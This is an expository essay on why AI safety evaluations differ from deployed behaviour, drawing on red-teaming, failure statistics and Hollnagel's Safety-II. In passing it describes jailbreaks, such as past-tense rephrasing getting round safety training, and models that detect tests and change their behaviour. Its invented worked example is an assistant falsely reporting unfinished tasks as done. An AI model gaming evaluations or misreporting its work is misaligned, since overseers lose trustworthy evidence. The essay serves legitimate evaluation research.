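# The gap between AI behaviour under evaluation and in everyday deployed work

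## What AI evaluations measure and how ordinary use can differ

An evaluation of an AI system is a test under conditions that the tester sets, usually before release. The tester chooses the tasks, writes the instructions, and decides which tools the system may use and what counts as a bad answer. Deployment is the use of the released system by people, including the developer's own staff, for their own work rather than tasks the tester chose. They connect the system to their own files and software and develop their own habits of trusting or checking it. The evaluation gap is the difference between what tests indicate about a system and what it does in use.

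Companies and governments rely partly on evaluations when deciding whether to release a model, so the size and direction of the gap between evaluated and everyday behaviour matter. Much safety testing looks for failures. People who work on the safety of aircraft, hospitals and industrial plants have an older dispute about whether failures are the best thing to study. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel argues for studying ordinary work that goes well. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects his account and wants engineers to design and operate the whole system to control its hazards. Few publications apply their dispute directly to AI, but researchers could similarly ask whether studying routine, successful use of an AI system would reveal risks that a search for failures misses.

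### Capability and propensity

Evaluators measure both capabilities and propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as something a system can do and a propensity as something it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a stricter definition from philosophers of machine learning, in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". By this definition, a model that could write a working computer virus but refuses every request for one still has the capability, and a tester who only counted refusals would miss it.

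Capability testers often work hard to get the best performance out of a model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this elicitation. The network brings together official evaluators from nine countries and the European Union. A tester who wants the upper bound of an ability may rewrite the prompts over successive runs until the model stops refusing or misreading the task. Few ordinary users would do this, so the resulting score is a fair measure of what a determined person could get from the model but a poor guide to what an office worker will see in everyday use. The guide also asks testers to consider external validity, meaning whether results under test conditions generalise to real-world conditions.

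Propensities need a different kind of measurement from capabilities. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out that more of a capability generally helps, while too much or too little of a propensity can do harm. One of their test items offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless model takes the $500 gamble and an overcautious one takes the $10, and both do worse than a model whose risk aversion falls in a range between theirs.

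The same paper makes a broader criticism. Testers usually report a propensity as a single score, such as the share of prompts on which a model flattered the user. That score depends on the mix of situations in the benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule), so a rate of flattery is meaningful only for a specified set of users and topics.

### Where the gap comes from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) synthesises the research with guidance from more than 100 experts. It judges that current methods do not reliably assess what models can do or what they tend to do, for three main reasons. First, many benchmarks do not measure what they are meant to measure. A multiple-choice format, for instance, lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Second, benchmark performance does not reliably predict behaviour in the real world. Third, models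 can be used in too many ways for testers to anticipate every failure. For example, rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get round some models' safety training.

Bengio and colleagues cite two studies for the second limitation. In one, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. In the other, models with strong benchmark results gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real medical interactions. The medical study is more direct evidence of a gap because it concerns actual use. The study of warm models could equally be a reason to choose better benchmarks.

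These limitations partly concern bad measurement, which would be a problem even if testers and users did exactly the same things. Grouping the other causes by what differs between a test and ordinary use helps show how the two diverge.

The mix of tasks in an evaluation may differ from the mix in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, says that pre-release tests generally contain prompts chosen because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real queries, and a second measure gave nearly the same contrast.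 The real queries came from ordinary use, so the result leaves open whether the benchmarks resemble what actual attackers type, as their designers intended.

The users, tools, permissions and human oversight may also differ between evaluation and ordinary use. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical clinical systems built on an identical model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first reply. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. Testing the model alone could not distinguish these systems, though a doctor would find them very different to work with. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz,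 2026) describes how a hiring tool that ranks applicants may sway a recruiter simply by putting some applications on top, especially when the recruiter is short of time. The tool's effect on hiring would therefore depend on the office's workload, even if its scores were exactly those the developer tested.

Finally, the model may detect the signs of a test and adapt to them. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* that the assumption behind safety benchmarks, that behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in deployment, fails if this happens.

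### How the mix changes the total

A short formula shows what a difference in the mix of tasks can do. Divide all the situations a system meets into types. Let *p(s)* be the share of cases that belong to type *s*, and *m(s)* the share of those cases in which the model misbehaves. Then

**overall rate of misbehaviour = Σ *p(s)* × *m(s)***

where Σ means adding up the products over all the types. The idea comes from software engineering, where the list of shares *p(s)* goes by the name of operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the formula for individual inputs, each of which either causes a failure or does not. Grouping the inputs into types yields the version above.

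In an invented example, an office assistant misbehaves when it reports an unfinished task as finished. Each task is either possible as the user described it or missing a file it requires. The tester suspects that missing files make false reports more likely, so nine tenths of the test tasks lack a required file. In ordinary use, one task in a hundred does.

| | Task is possible | File is missing | Overall rate in the test | Overall rate in use |
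|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test cases | 10% | 90% | | |
| Share of ordinary use | 99% | 1% | | |
| Model A, false reports | 0.1% | 20% | 18.0% | 0.3% |
| Model B, false reports | 2% | 0.5% | 0.65% | 2.0% |

For Model A the test total is 0.10 × 0.001 + 0.90 × 0.20, or about 18 percent. In use it is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.20, or about 0.3 percent. The totals differ by a factor of sixty even though the model behaves identically in each situation. A test total can also understate the rate in use, as it does for Model B, whose rate in use is three times its rate in the test. A buyer who compared only the test totals would choose Model B and get several times as many false reports as with Model A.

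Real scores also change with the mix of tasks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. Zhao reports that the model scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2 percent on another. Changing only the assumed mix of the two sets substantially changed the estimate of the model's reliability. A plain weighted average, which is much simpler than the paper's statistical model, gives 87 percent for a user who brings nine tasks of the first kind for every one of the second, and 59 percent for a user with the reverse mix.

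If the mix of cases were the only difference, testers could largely correct for it. They could keep testing hard cases more often than users meet them, then reweight the results by how often each type occurs in real use, a standard technique called importance sampling. This requires knowing those frequencies and including some cases of every type that matters in the test. On the second condition, Kaur states that passing any number of test prompts places no upper limit on harm in deployment unless some assumption links the test prompts to the deployment prompts. The harm may occur in types of cases that the test hardly covered.

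Each type also has to be fairly uniform. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) recommends drawing the boundaries by features that predict difficulty, such as the kind of task and the evidence available for it. This is hard to do. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's formatting but not its meaning shifted the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points.

Reweighting does not correct for the other two sources of the gap. A change of surroundings, or a model that detects the test, alters *m(s)* itself, so the model misbehaves at a different rate when a tester presents a missing file than when a user does. New tools and permissions can also add situations that had no counterpart in the test. Neither effect can be calculated from the test results, so someone has to observe the system in use or closely reproduce the conditions of use.

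### Searching, counting and explaining

One way to test an AI system's safety is to search for failures in chosen hard cases. The best-known method is red-teaming, in which people or programs act as adversaries. Finding a failure proves that it is possible and often gives the developer something to fix, but neither a single finding nor the number of faults found shows how often failures will happen. Zhao cites a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

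Counting failures in a representative sample of ordinary use gives a failure rate. Zhao compares searching for failures deliberately to driving practice, where an instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres, and counting them to the driving test, where an examiner wants to know how the candidate drives under roughly normal conditions. Counting can easily miss rare events. By Kaur's figures, if a model does something terrible once in 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no instance of it. A deliberate search is much more likely to find it, provided that the searcher guesses roughly where to look.

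Hollnagel proposes explaining how ordinary success comes about, which is different from counting failures. Suppose that Model A is deployed and 997 of 1,000 tasks end without a false report. Someone counting failures would use the 997 only as part of the denominator, while someone studying success would ask what produced them. Staff may have learned to attach the file instead of naming its folder, so that files seldom go missing. One careful colleague may check every finished spreadsheet before it is sent out and catch the false reports that do occur. Neither habit is visible in the failure rate, though both might disappear if the software or staff changed. A developer who counts misbehaviour in a random sample of everyday conversations is therefore still studying failures.

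### Hazard and loss

Safety engineers distinguish losses from hazards. A loss is an outcome that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, a theft or the exposure of medical records. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss. If an assistant reports that it has added a penicillin allergy to a patient's record but has not done so, the hazard exists from that moment. If a nurse catches the omission, no loss follows, and anyone who later reviews the outcomes will see only that the patient received the right drug.

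The distinction also limits how well a rate of misbehaviour can measure safety. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that an unreliable system can be safe if its frequent failures are always harmless, and that a system that counts as reliable can be unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic. In the example of the two invented office assistants, Model A gives about 3,000 false reports over a million ordinary tasks and Model B gives nearly 20,000. But 2,000 of Model A's false reports concern missing files, compared with 50 of Model B's. If a false report about a missing file can lead to a death and the others lead to a few minutes of rework, Model B is safer, although it misbehaves more than six times as often.

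## The case for testing AI by looking for failures

If one rare kind of false report can kill a patient while the common kinds cause a few minutes of rework, a tester with limited time has good reason to concentrate on the rare kind. Failure-focused testers therefore pick cases likely to bring out harmful behaviour or dangerous abilities, and accept that these cases will look little like an ordinary working day. Their methods include red-teaming, dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could do something such as help build a weapon, and stress tests, which put a model in situations that make misbehaviour more likely.

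### Severe harm, adversaries and late evidence

Developers organise their safety frameworks around a small number of severe harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability "that create new risks of severe harm", and OpenAI (2026) still described it in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets similar thresholds. One applies to AI systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic recommends that a developer at this threshold make a strong argument that neither using its products nor stealing its model will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A record of harmless conversations adds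 little to that argument, because even millions of requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas do not show what the model would give someone who wanted a weapon.

Refusals can hide dangerous abilities, so testers may remove the refusals that users would meet. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested whether a "helpful-only" version, without the usual training to refuse, could run an online influence campaign. This version fell well short of the ability needed to run one on its own, and the fully trained model refused the tasks.

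Attackers are also a reason to distrust averages over past use. They keep trying after a refusal, and once one of them finds a prompt that works, others can copy it. The share of last month's conversations that contained a successful attack may therefore be a poor guide to next month's. Anthropic's policy relies on red-teaming, threat intelligence and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) to keep assessing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The company wants its red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined. OpenAI used automated red-teaming to find jailbreaks that worked across many requests, and improved the safeguards around its GPT-5.6 model to cover them. Its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for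 GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers sometimes have to decide how to handle a model before there is any evidence from its use. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes such a decision, made in August while Astra was still unreleased. Internal tests could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level, at which a model can, for example, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. When it later released Astra, OpenAI (2026) classed it as the company's first model at the Critical level. If the company had waited for evidence from customers' use, some customers might have used Astra to break into other people's computers.

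Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is a weak finding, and some of these precautions may prove unnecessary. A high score does not always settle whether a dangerous ability exists either. A helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 scored in a range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive. The test used simulated people as targets and appeared to have become too easy to distinguish between models.

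### What a clean sample can rule out

The statistical argument for searching deliberately begins with a sample that contains no failures. Suppose that the true rate of some failure is *p* and that a tester draws *N* conversations at random. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

**(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *N* ≈ 3 / *N***

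If an AI system shows no failures in n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. Medicine has long used this "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read that an operation had caused no complications.

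Applied to AI, the rule shows that a clean sample proves little about rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of 1 million would contain 0.1 such failures on average, so it would have a 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10 percent, chance of containing at least one. A billion conversations would contain about 100 such failures.

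| Conversations sampled | 95% upper bound if none fails | Failures in a billion conversations at that bound | Chance that the sample contains a one-in-10-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 | 10% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 | 95% |

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

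A clean sample of 1 million conversations is compatible with 3,000 failures in a billion and also with none, so the upper bound is not an estimate of the failure rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the upper bound as a cautious estimate may give misleading results in later calculations. They recommend combining the sample with other knowledge about the event, which for an AI model could include the results of a stress test.

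The rule of three also assumes that the tester recognises every failure in the sample. Williams and colleagues were more cautious when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 items from the deployment of GPT-5.4. They assumed that they would be certain to notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. The lowest rate they could then exclude was about 0.003 percent, or nearly 30,000 cases in a billion, which is roughly seven times the 3/*N* bound.

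Deliberately searching for a rare failure can find it with far fewer tests than random sampling. Suppose a model fails only when someone asks for help with a particular kind of attack. One conversation in a million contains such a request, and the model complies with a tenth of them. The failure then occurs once in 10 million conversations, so a random sample of a million will probably miss it. A tester who writes 100 such requests can expect ten failures, and the chance of seeing none is about 3 in 100,000. But if the tester picks the wrong kind of attack, the 100 requests provide no information about this failure.

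### What 210 safety benchmarks look for

The main criticism of failure-focused testing is that testers mostly look where they already expect trouble. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classified 170 (81 percent) as covering only predefined, known risks. A typical example runs a fixed list of jailbreaks against a model. Another 33 searched for new forms of risks that researchers already anticipated, and five covered problems well known elsewhere in machine learning but neglected by safety testers. Only two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen. In one of these, researchers used a language model to write the tests, so a deliberate search can find unforeseen risks if its designers allow for them.

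The review also found that 166 benchmarks, or 79 percent, rely solely or mainly on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. This is a problem for the defence of failure-focused testing, which rests largely on the severity of the failures. HarmBench, for example, reports one attack success rate across very different kinds of harm, so a reader cannot tell from it whether a model reproduces copyrighted lyrics or helps with a chemical weapon.

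Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their exact counts as indicative of trends. Their review covers benchmarks, most of which use fixed test data, so it applies less directly to a red team that changes its approach after each refusal. But red teams also usually start from a prepared list of harms, and a developer that tracks three areas of severe risk will look hardest in those three.

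### Weighting failures by how common the requests are

To make benchmark scores more informative about deployment, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate by how common the relevant requests are:

**calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests**

This is one term in the weighted sum that gives a model's overall rate of misbehaviour, measured here as failure to refuse. The example uses Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, and takes the shares from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The figures show how the method works and do not describe current models.

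| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Unrefused requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |

The model's refusal rates for hateful or toxic requests and for self-harm requests look similar. After weighting by how often people make each kind of request, though, the model answers about six times as many hateful or toxic requests as self-harm requests, because people make more of them and the model refuses a smaller share. This comparison still doesn't account for severity.

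Yu and colleagues include severity in a second illustration, which uses models from 2026 and simulated conversations with American teenagers about mental health. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short of a "good" rating 12.5 percent of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. That figure could help a public health agency decide which company to approach first, but it would mislead a parent choosing between the two products.

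The weighting also depends on data that may not exist. When Yu and colleagues estimated a chat service's yearly liability for copyright violations, they found no reliable figure for the share of jailbreak attempts that concern copyright. They instead used the share of all conversations that contain common jailbreak patterns, about 1 percent. This substitution is reasonable because they intended only an estimate to the nearest power of ten.

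This problem is worse for the most severe risks. Requests for help with a biological weapon may be almost absent from past conversations, so the formula would give a frequency close to zero regardless of how the model would respond to the few people who make them. Past requests also reveal little about new abilities, because people had no reason to ask an earlier model for something it could not do. Williams and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own work, since old conversations may not reveal risks from a model's new tools and capabilities.

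### Whether stress tests need to estimate frequency

Defenders of failure-focused testing can reply that stress tests were never meant to estimate how often things go wrong. This is a good reply for dangerous-capability tests. A developer deciding whether a model could help a novice build a weapon needs to know whether the ability exists and how well the safeguards resist a determined attacker. Neither depends on the share of office workers who will run into the problem.

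The reply is weaker as a description of how developers have used stress tests. According to Williams and colleagues, evaluations before release have generally aimed to test how a model responds in very rare situations and to characterise its misbehaviour, including how often it will occur in deployment. OpenAI has a set of tests called Challenging Prompts, made from real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. It uses these tests in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, and in decisions about whether to launch, according to its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

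These tests predicted changes in actual use poorly. Across three successive changes of model, Williams and colleagues found 13 cases in which the rate of a type of disallowed content in actual use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Challenging Prompts predicted the right direction in seven of them, about as often as chance would, while replaying ordinary conversations with the new model did so in 12. Three of the six misses were ties concerning extremist content. The test recorded no failures for any of the models, so it showed no change, but the rate in use went from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, then to 0.8 and then to 4.6. Without these ties, the test was right in seven cases out of ten. Thirteen cases from one company is a small sample, but it is enough to show that a model can score better on hard prompts without misbehaving less in ordinary use.

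Comparisons between models need careful wording. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol "in higher-risk scenarios", citing tests on difficult requests from real use and attacks by human red-teamers. The tests support this narrower claim, but not the claim that Astra produces fewer harmful replies overall.

Researchers can also design a search for failures that estimates how often they occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues note that a prompt that fails to break a model once may succeed on the thousandth try. For each query, they measured the probability *p* of a harmful output and converted it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). The highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to a much larger number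 of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's internal activity to make harmful outputs more common, samples from the altered model, and reweights the results to estimate the original model's rate.

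Both methods estimate how often a model fails on queries that the tester supplies. Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances, and they assumed that queries in deployment would come from the same distribution. They forecast how often a model would fail if people sent it 90,000 such requests. A developer needs records of use to learn how many people will send such requests and how they will word them.

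## Hollnagel's case for studying work that goes well

Records of deployed use consist mostly of ordinary work that harmed nobody. Erik Hollnagel thinks the study of safety should begin with such work. He developed his argument for hospitals, aviation and industrial plants, and his main texts do not discuss AI models.

### Two definitions of safety

*From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on patient safety (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), defines Safety-I as a state in which as few things as possible go wrong. Organisations that work by this definition look for the cause of an accident or recognised risk, then remove that cause or put a barrier in its way. The paper defines Safety-II as a system's ability to function as required under varying conditions, so that as many outcomes as possible are acceptable.

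These definitions are arithmetically almost equivalent, since a system in which 3 tasks in 1,000 go wrong is one in which 997 go right, but they lead people to investigate different things. According to Hollnagel and colleagues, Safety-I is based on the assumption that a system either works or malfunctions, and that malfunctions cause accidents. People then look like the least reliable component because their performance varies most, so managers try to hold them more closely to the procedure. In Safety-II, people's performance varies because their working conditions vary, and the work would stop without that variation in performance.

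In the white paper, Hollnagel and colleagues argue that if something fails once in 10,000 times, it goes right 9,999 times, yet accident investigators, incident databases and safety conferences concentrate on the single failure. Failures are more common in hospitals, where they put the failure rate at a few percent of patients and sometimes as high as 10 percent, depending on who counts and how.

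These proportions are a weak argument on their own, because an investigator may learn no more from nine thousand nearly identical successes than from the first ten. The case for studying successes depends on a further claim about where successes and failures come from.

### The same adjustments behind success and failure

Written procedures cannot cover every situation staff meet. A colleague is off sick, a test result is late, or two patients need the same nurse. People adjust their work to fit, usually with too little time and information to do it perfectly, and the result is nearly always good enough. Hollnagel and colleagues argue that many accidents come from these same adjustments when several combine unexpectedly. They call it "a safe bet" that whatever went wrong had gone right many times before. An investigator should therefore find out how the task usually succeeds before looking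 for what was special about the day it failed.

Hollnagel calls one very common adjustment the efficiency–thoroughness trade-off. People have limited time and effort to divide between preparing a task and doing it. A nurse has to check drug charts carefully enough to avoid giving someone the wrong drug, but quickly enough to reach every patient. Most workplaces push people towards efficiency. According to the white paper, managers and regulators make the same trade-off when they count the few events that fail because counting the many that succeed would take longer.

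Hollnagel and his co-authors call Safety-II complementary to the older approach, Safety-I. They accept that most adverse events are simple, or that people can treat them as simple without serious consequences. But their advice that organisations choose events to study by frequency rather than severity is harder to reconcile with failure-focused testing. They argue that frequent small events are easier to understand and change, and may cost more in total.

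The value of this advice depends on how the severe failures arise. If a fatal error comes from the same shortcut that usually causes a few minutes of rework, studying the shortcut on ordinary days could prevent the death. But the advice does not extend to someone asking an AI model for help with a weapon, because that request is not an everyday adjustment that happened to turn out badly.

Hollnagel and colleagues accept that a technical component either works or fails, and reject this description only for people and organisations. In his book *Safety-I and Safety-II*, which Darby (2014) reviewed for an aviation safety magazine in *Right Flight*, Hollnagel explains that machines do not need to adjust because people keep their operating conditions stable. Nobody does this for a language model, whose users give it incomplete instructions that it completes by guessing. An assistant that guesses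 which of two similarly named files the user wants to delete may nearly always be right, but the same method will occasionally destroy the wrong file. Such guessing looks much like an everyday adjustment, although calling it one extends the theory to a kind of machine that Hollnagel did not have in mind.

### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, Hollnagel (2017) uses "work-as-imagined" for people's assumptions about how work should be done and "work-as-done" for how people actually do it. He traces the distinction to French ergonomists of the 1950s. Everyone imagines work, including the person about to do it. People who plan their own morning soon notice when the plan fails and change it, but people who write procedures for others, at another time and place, get little of this feedback. By analogy, a tester who writes tasks for an AI evaluation months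 before release is in a similar position.

In Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance*, the human factors consultant Dominic Furniss describes a case from an intensive care unit, where he and the safety researcher Mark Sujan were studying how hospitals might introduce AI and automation. They found that nurses sometimes gave patients drugs that no doctor had prescribed. Hospital rules forbade this, but nurses did it when a patient needed the drug urgently and no doctor was available. They considered it less risky when the nurse was experienced and the drug was mild or one the patient was already receiving.

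The researchers thought of a way to build this practice into a new system. The nurse would record the unprescribed drug, and the software would immediately prompt a doctor to review it. The nurses said this was impossible. They were uncomfortable even telling managers about the practice, because they expected managers to "double down and exclude it". An automated prescribing system that followed the official rules might therefore have blocked the drug, forcing nurses to delay urgent treatment or find a workaround, possibly one more dangerous than the existing practice.

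Hollnagel recommends that managers use the difference between the procedure and the work to learn what shapes the work and to keep the variation within acceptable limits. He recommends neither forcing the work to match the procedure nor rewriting the procedure to match whatever people do. Deciding which variation is acceptable is the difficult part. Furniss does not count how often nurses gave unprescribed drugs or report what happened to the patients, so his account shows that the practice existed, but not whether it was safe.

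### What accident reports leave out

Suppose that a hospital tried to answer that question from its accident reports. In an invented example, nurses give 100,000 urgent doses in a year and 100 patients come to harm. In 80 of those 100 cases, the nurse had given the drug before a doctor prescribed it. A manager who read only the reports would probably conclude that early dosing was dangerous and forbid it. The full figures might look like this:

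| | Patient harmed | Patient not harmed | All doses | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug given before prescription | 80 | 79,920 | 80,000 | 0.1% |
| Drug given after prescription | 20 | 19,980 | 20,000 | 0.1% |

Early dosing is present in 80 percent of the harmful cases because it is present in 80 percent of all cases, and the rate of harm is the same either way. The 100 accident reports would be identical if nurses had given more or fewer of the doses early, but the rates of harm would differ. If nurses had given only 40,000 doses early, the rate would be 0.2 percent for early doses and about 0.03 percent for the rest, and the manager's conclusion would be right. If they had given 95,000 early, the rates would be about 0.08 percent and 0.4 percent, and waiting for a prescription would look like the more dangerous practice.

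Hollnagel comes close to this point when he writes that whatever fails has usually succeeded many times before. In slides from a talk, Hollnagel (2021) asks whether anyone could understand a happy marriage by studying only divorces, an analogy he credits to the patient safety researcher Marit de Vos. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein states the problem directly in *The normal work of creating reliability* (2026), on the blog Surfing Complexity. He compares investigators who look at people's adaptations only after an incident to someone who studies lottery winners to learn how to win. The winners may well share some habits, but even more of the losers have the same habits.

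Filling in the missing column need not take much work. A random sample of 200 harmless doses would usually be enough to tell whether nurses gave 40 percent or 80 percent of all harmless doses early. Epidemiologists routinely sample this way in case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who do not.

Even the complete table could mislead. Nurses may give drugs early mainly to the sickest patients, who are more likely to come to harm anyway, so the comparison should be between patients who were about equally ill. The comparison also requires enough accidents, which makes it nearly useless for disasters that have happened once or never. The table is unnecessary for habits that are obviously dangerous, such as injecting from an unlabelled syringe.

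Hollnagel does not apply this reasoning to AI, but it applies there too. For example, 80 percent of the people who report that an AI assistant deleted the wrong file might have switched off its confirmation requests. If 80 percent of all users have switched them off, the reports are no evidence that the requests prevent such deletions. People who keep them on may click "yes" without reading. To find out whether the requests help, a developer would have to look at sessions in which nothing went wrong.

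### How to study ordinary work

Hollnagel's main technique is to interview the people who do the work. Darby quotes questions from Hollnagel's book, including "What do you do if information is missing?" and "How often do you change the way you work?" Hollnagel expects people to answer such questions freely because they are less defensive about their successes than about their mistakes. The intensive care nurses are a reason not to rely on this. They kept their workaround from their managers because it broke a rule, even though it had presumably gone well many times.

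Field observation can catch habits that people forget or prefer not to mention, but it takes a lot of time. *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well* (Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of ways to learn from successful health care, describes two projects whose researchers spent between 60 and 104 hours watching hospital staff. In one of them, the researchers also conducted fifteen interviews of 45 to 90 minutes each.

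Hollnagel devised the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, or FRAM, to organise the findings from the interviews and observations. An analyst first chooses a piece of work to study, then lists its functions, meaning the things that people, machines or organisations must do for the work to succeed. The analyst describes each function by six aspects, records how it varies in practice, and traces how that variation affects the other functions. The analyst then looks for ways to dampen harmful combinations of variation or encourage useful ones.

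Medication reconciliation at hospital discharge is a convenient example. Before a patient goes home, staff compile an accurate list of the patient's medicines and correct any unintended discrepancies. One function in this process is for a nurse to explain the medicines to the patient. An analyst might describe it as follows:

| Aspect | What it records | Explaining the medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | The physician decides to discharge the patient |
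| Output | What the function produces | The patient knows what to take and when |
| Precondition | What must be true beforehand | Someone has checked the medication list |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | A nurse with time and the right knowledge |
| Control | What guides or limits the function | The ward's discharge protocol |
| Time | When it must happen, or how long it may take | Before the patient leaves |

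Analysts connect functions by identifying where the output of one supplies an aspect of another. The physician's decision, for example, is the output of the morning round and an input to the nurse's work. If the round ends late, the nurse gets the decision late, but the patient's departure may not move, so the nurse has less time. A nurse who does not feel able to explain a complicated set of medicines then phones the pharmacy without warning, which leaves the pharmacy less time for the next patient's list. Everyone in this chain has made a sensible adjustment. An analyst looking for a broken component would find none, but a patient might still go home with the wrong tablets.

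Several of these details come from *Enhancing team process improvement* (van Dijk, van Eikenhorst and Wagner, 2026), which used FRAM to study medication reconciliation on nine cardiology and orthopaedic wards in Dutch hospitals. The researchers interviewed 63 nurses, physicians and pharmacy technicians, then compared models of the official process with models of the process in practice. The real process had more activities, involved more people and was less linear. When time or staff were short, people had to choose between working thoroughly and working quickly. On one ward, physicians had no fixed time for deciding who could go home, so nurses and pharmacy technicians had to do the reconciliation at the last minute.

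An organisation can also apply FRAM to a procedure it has not yet introduced. In *Where the rubber meets the road*, Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel (2015) used it to look for steps in draft intensive care guidelines that would conflict with how staff already worked. A developer could similarly model how office staff do a job before adding an AI agent to their workflow.

### What happened when hospitals tried it

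Much of the practical experience with Safety-II comes from hospitals, and studies there have focused more on what staff learned than on whether patients became safer. Birkeli and colleagues screened 5,298 records published up to February 2023 and found 22 articles describing 16 tools for learning from work that goes well. Five contained no empirical evaluation. In most of the others, researchers assessed whether a tool gave insight into everyday work or improved staff morale, usually by surveying or interviewing staff. The review left out FRAM, which earlier reviews had covered.

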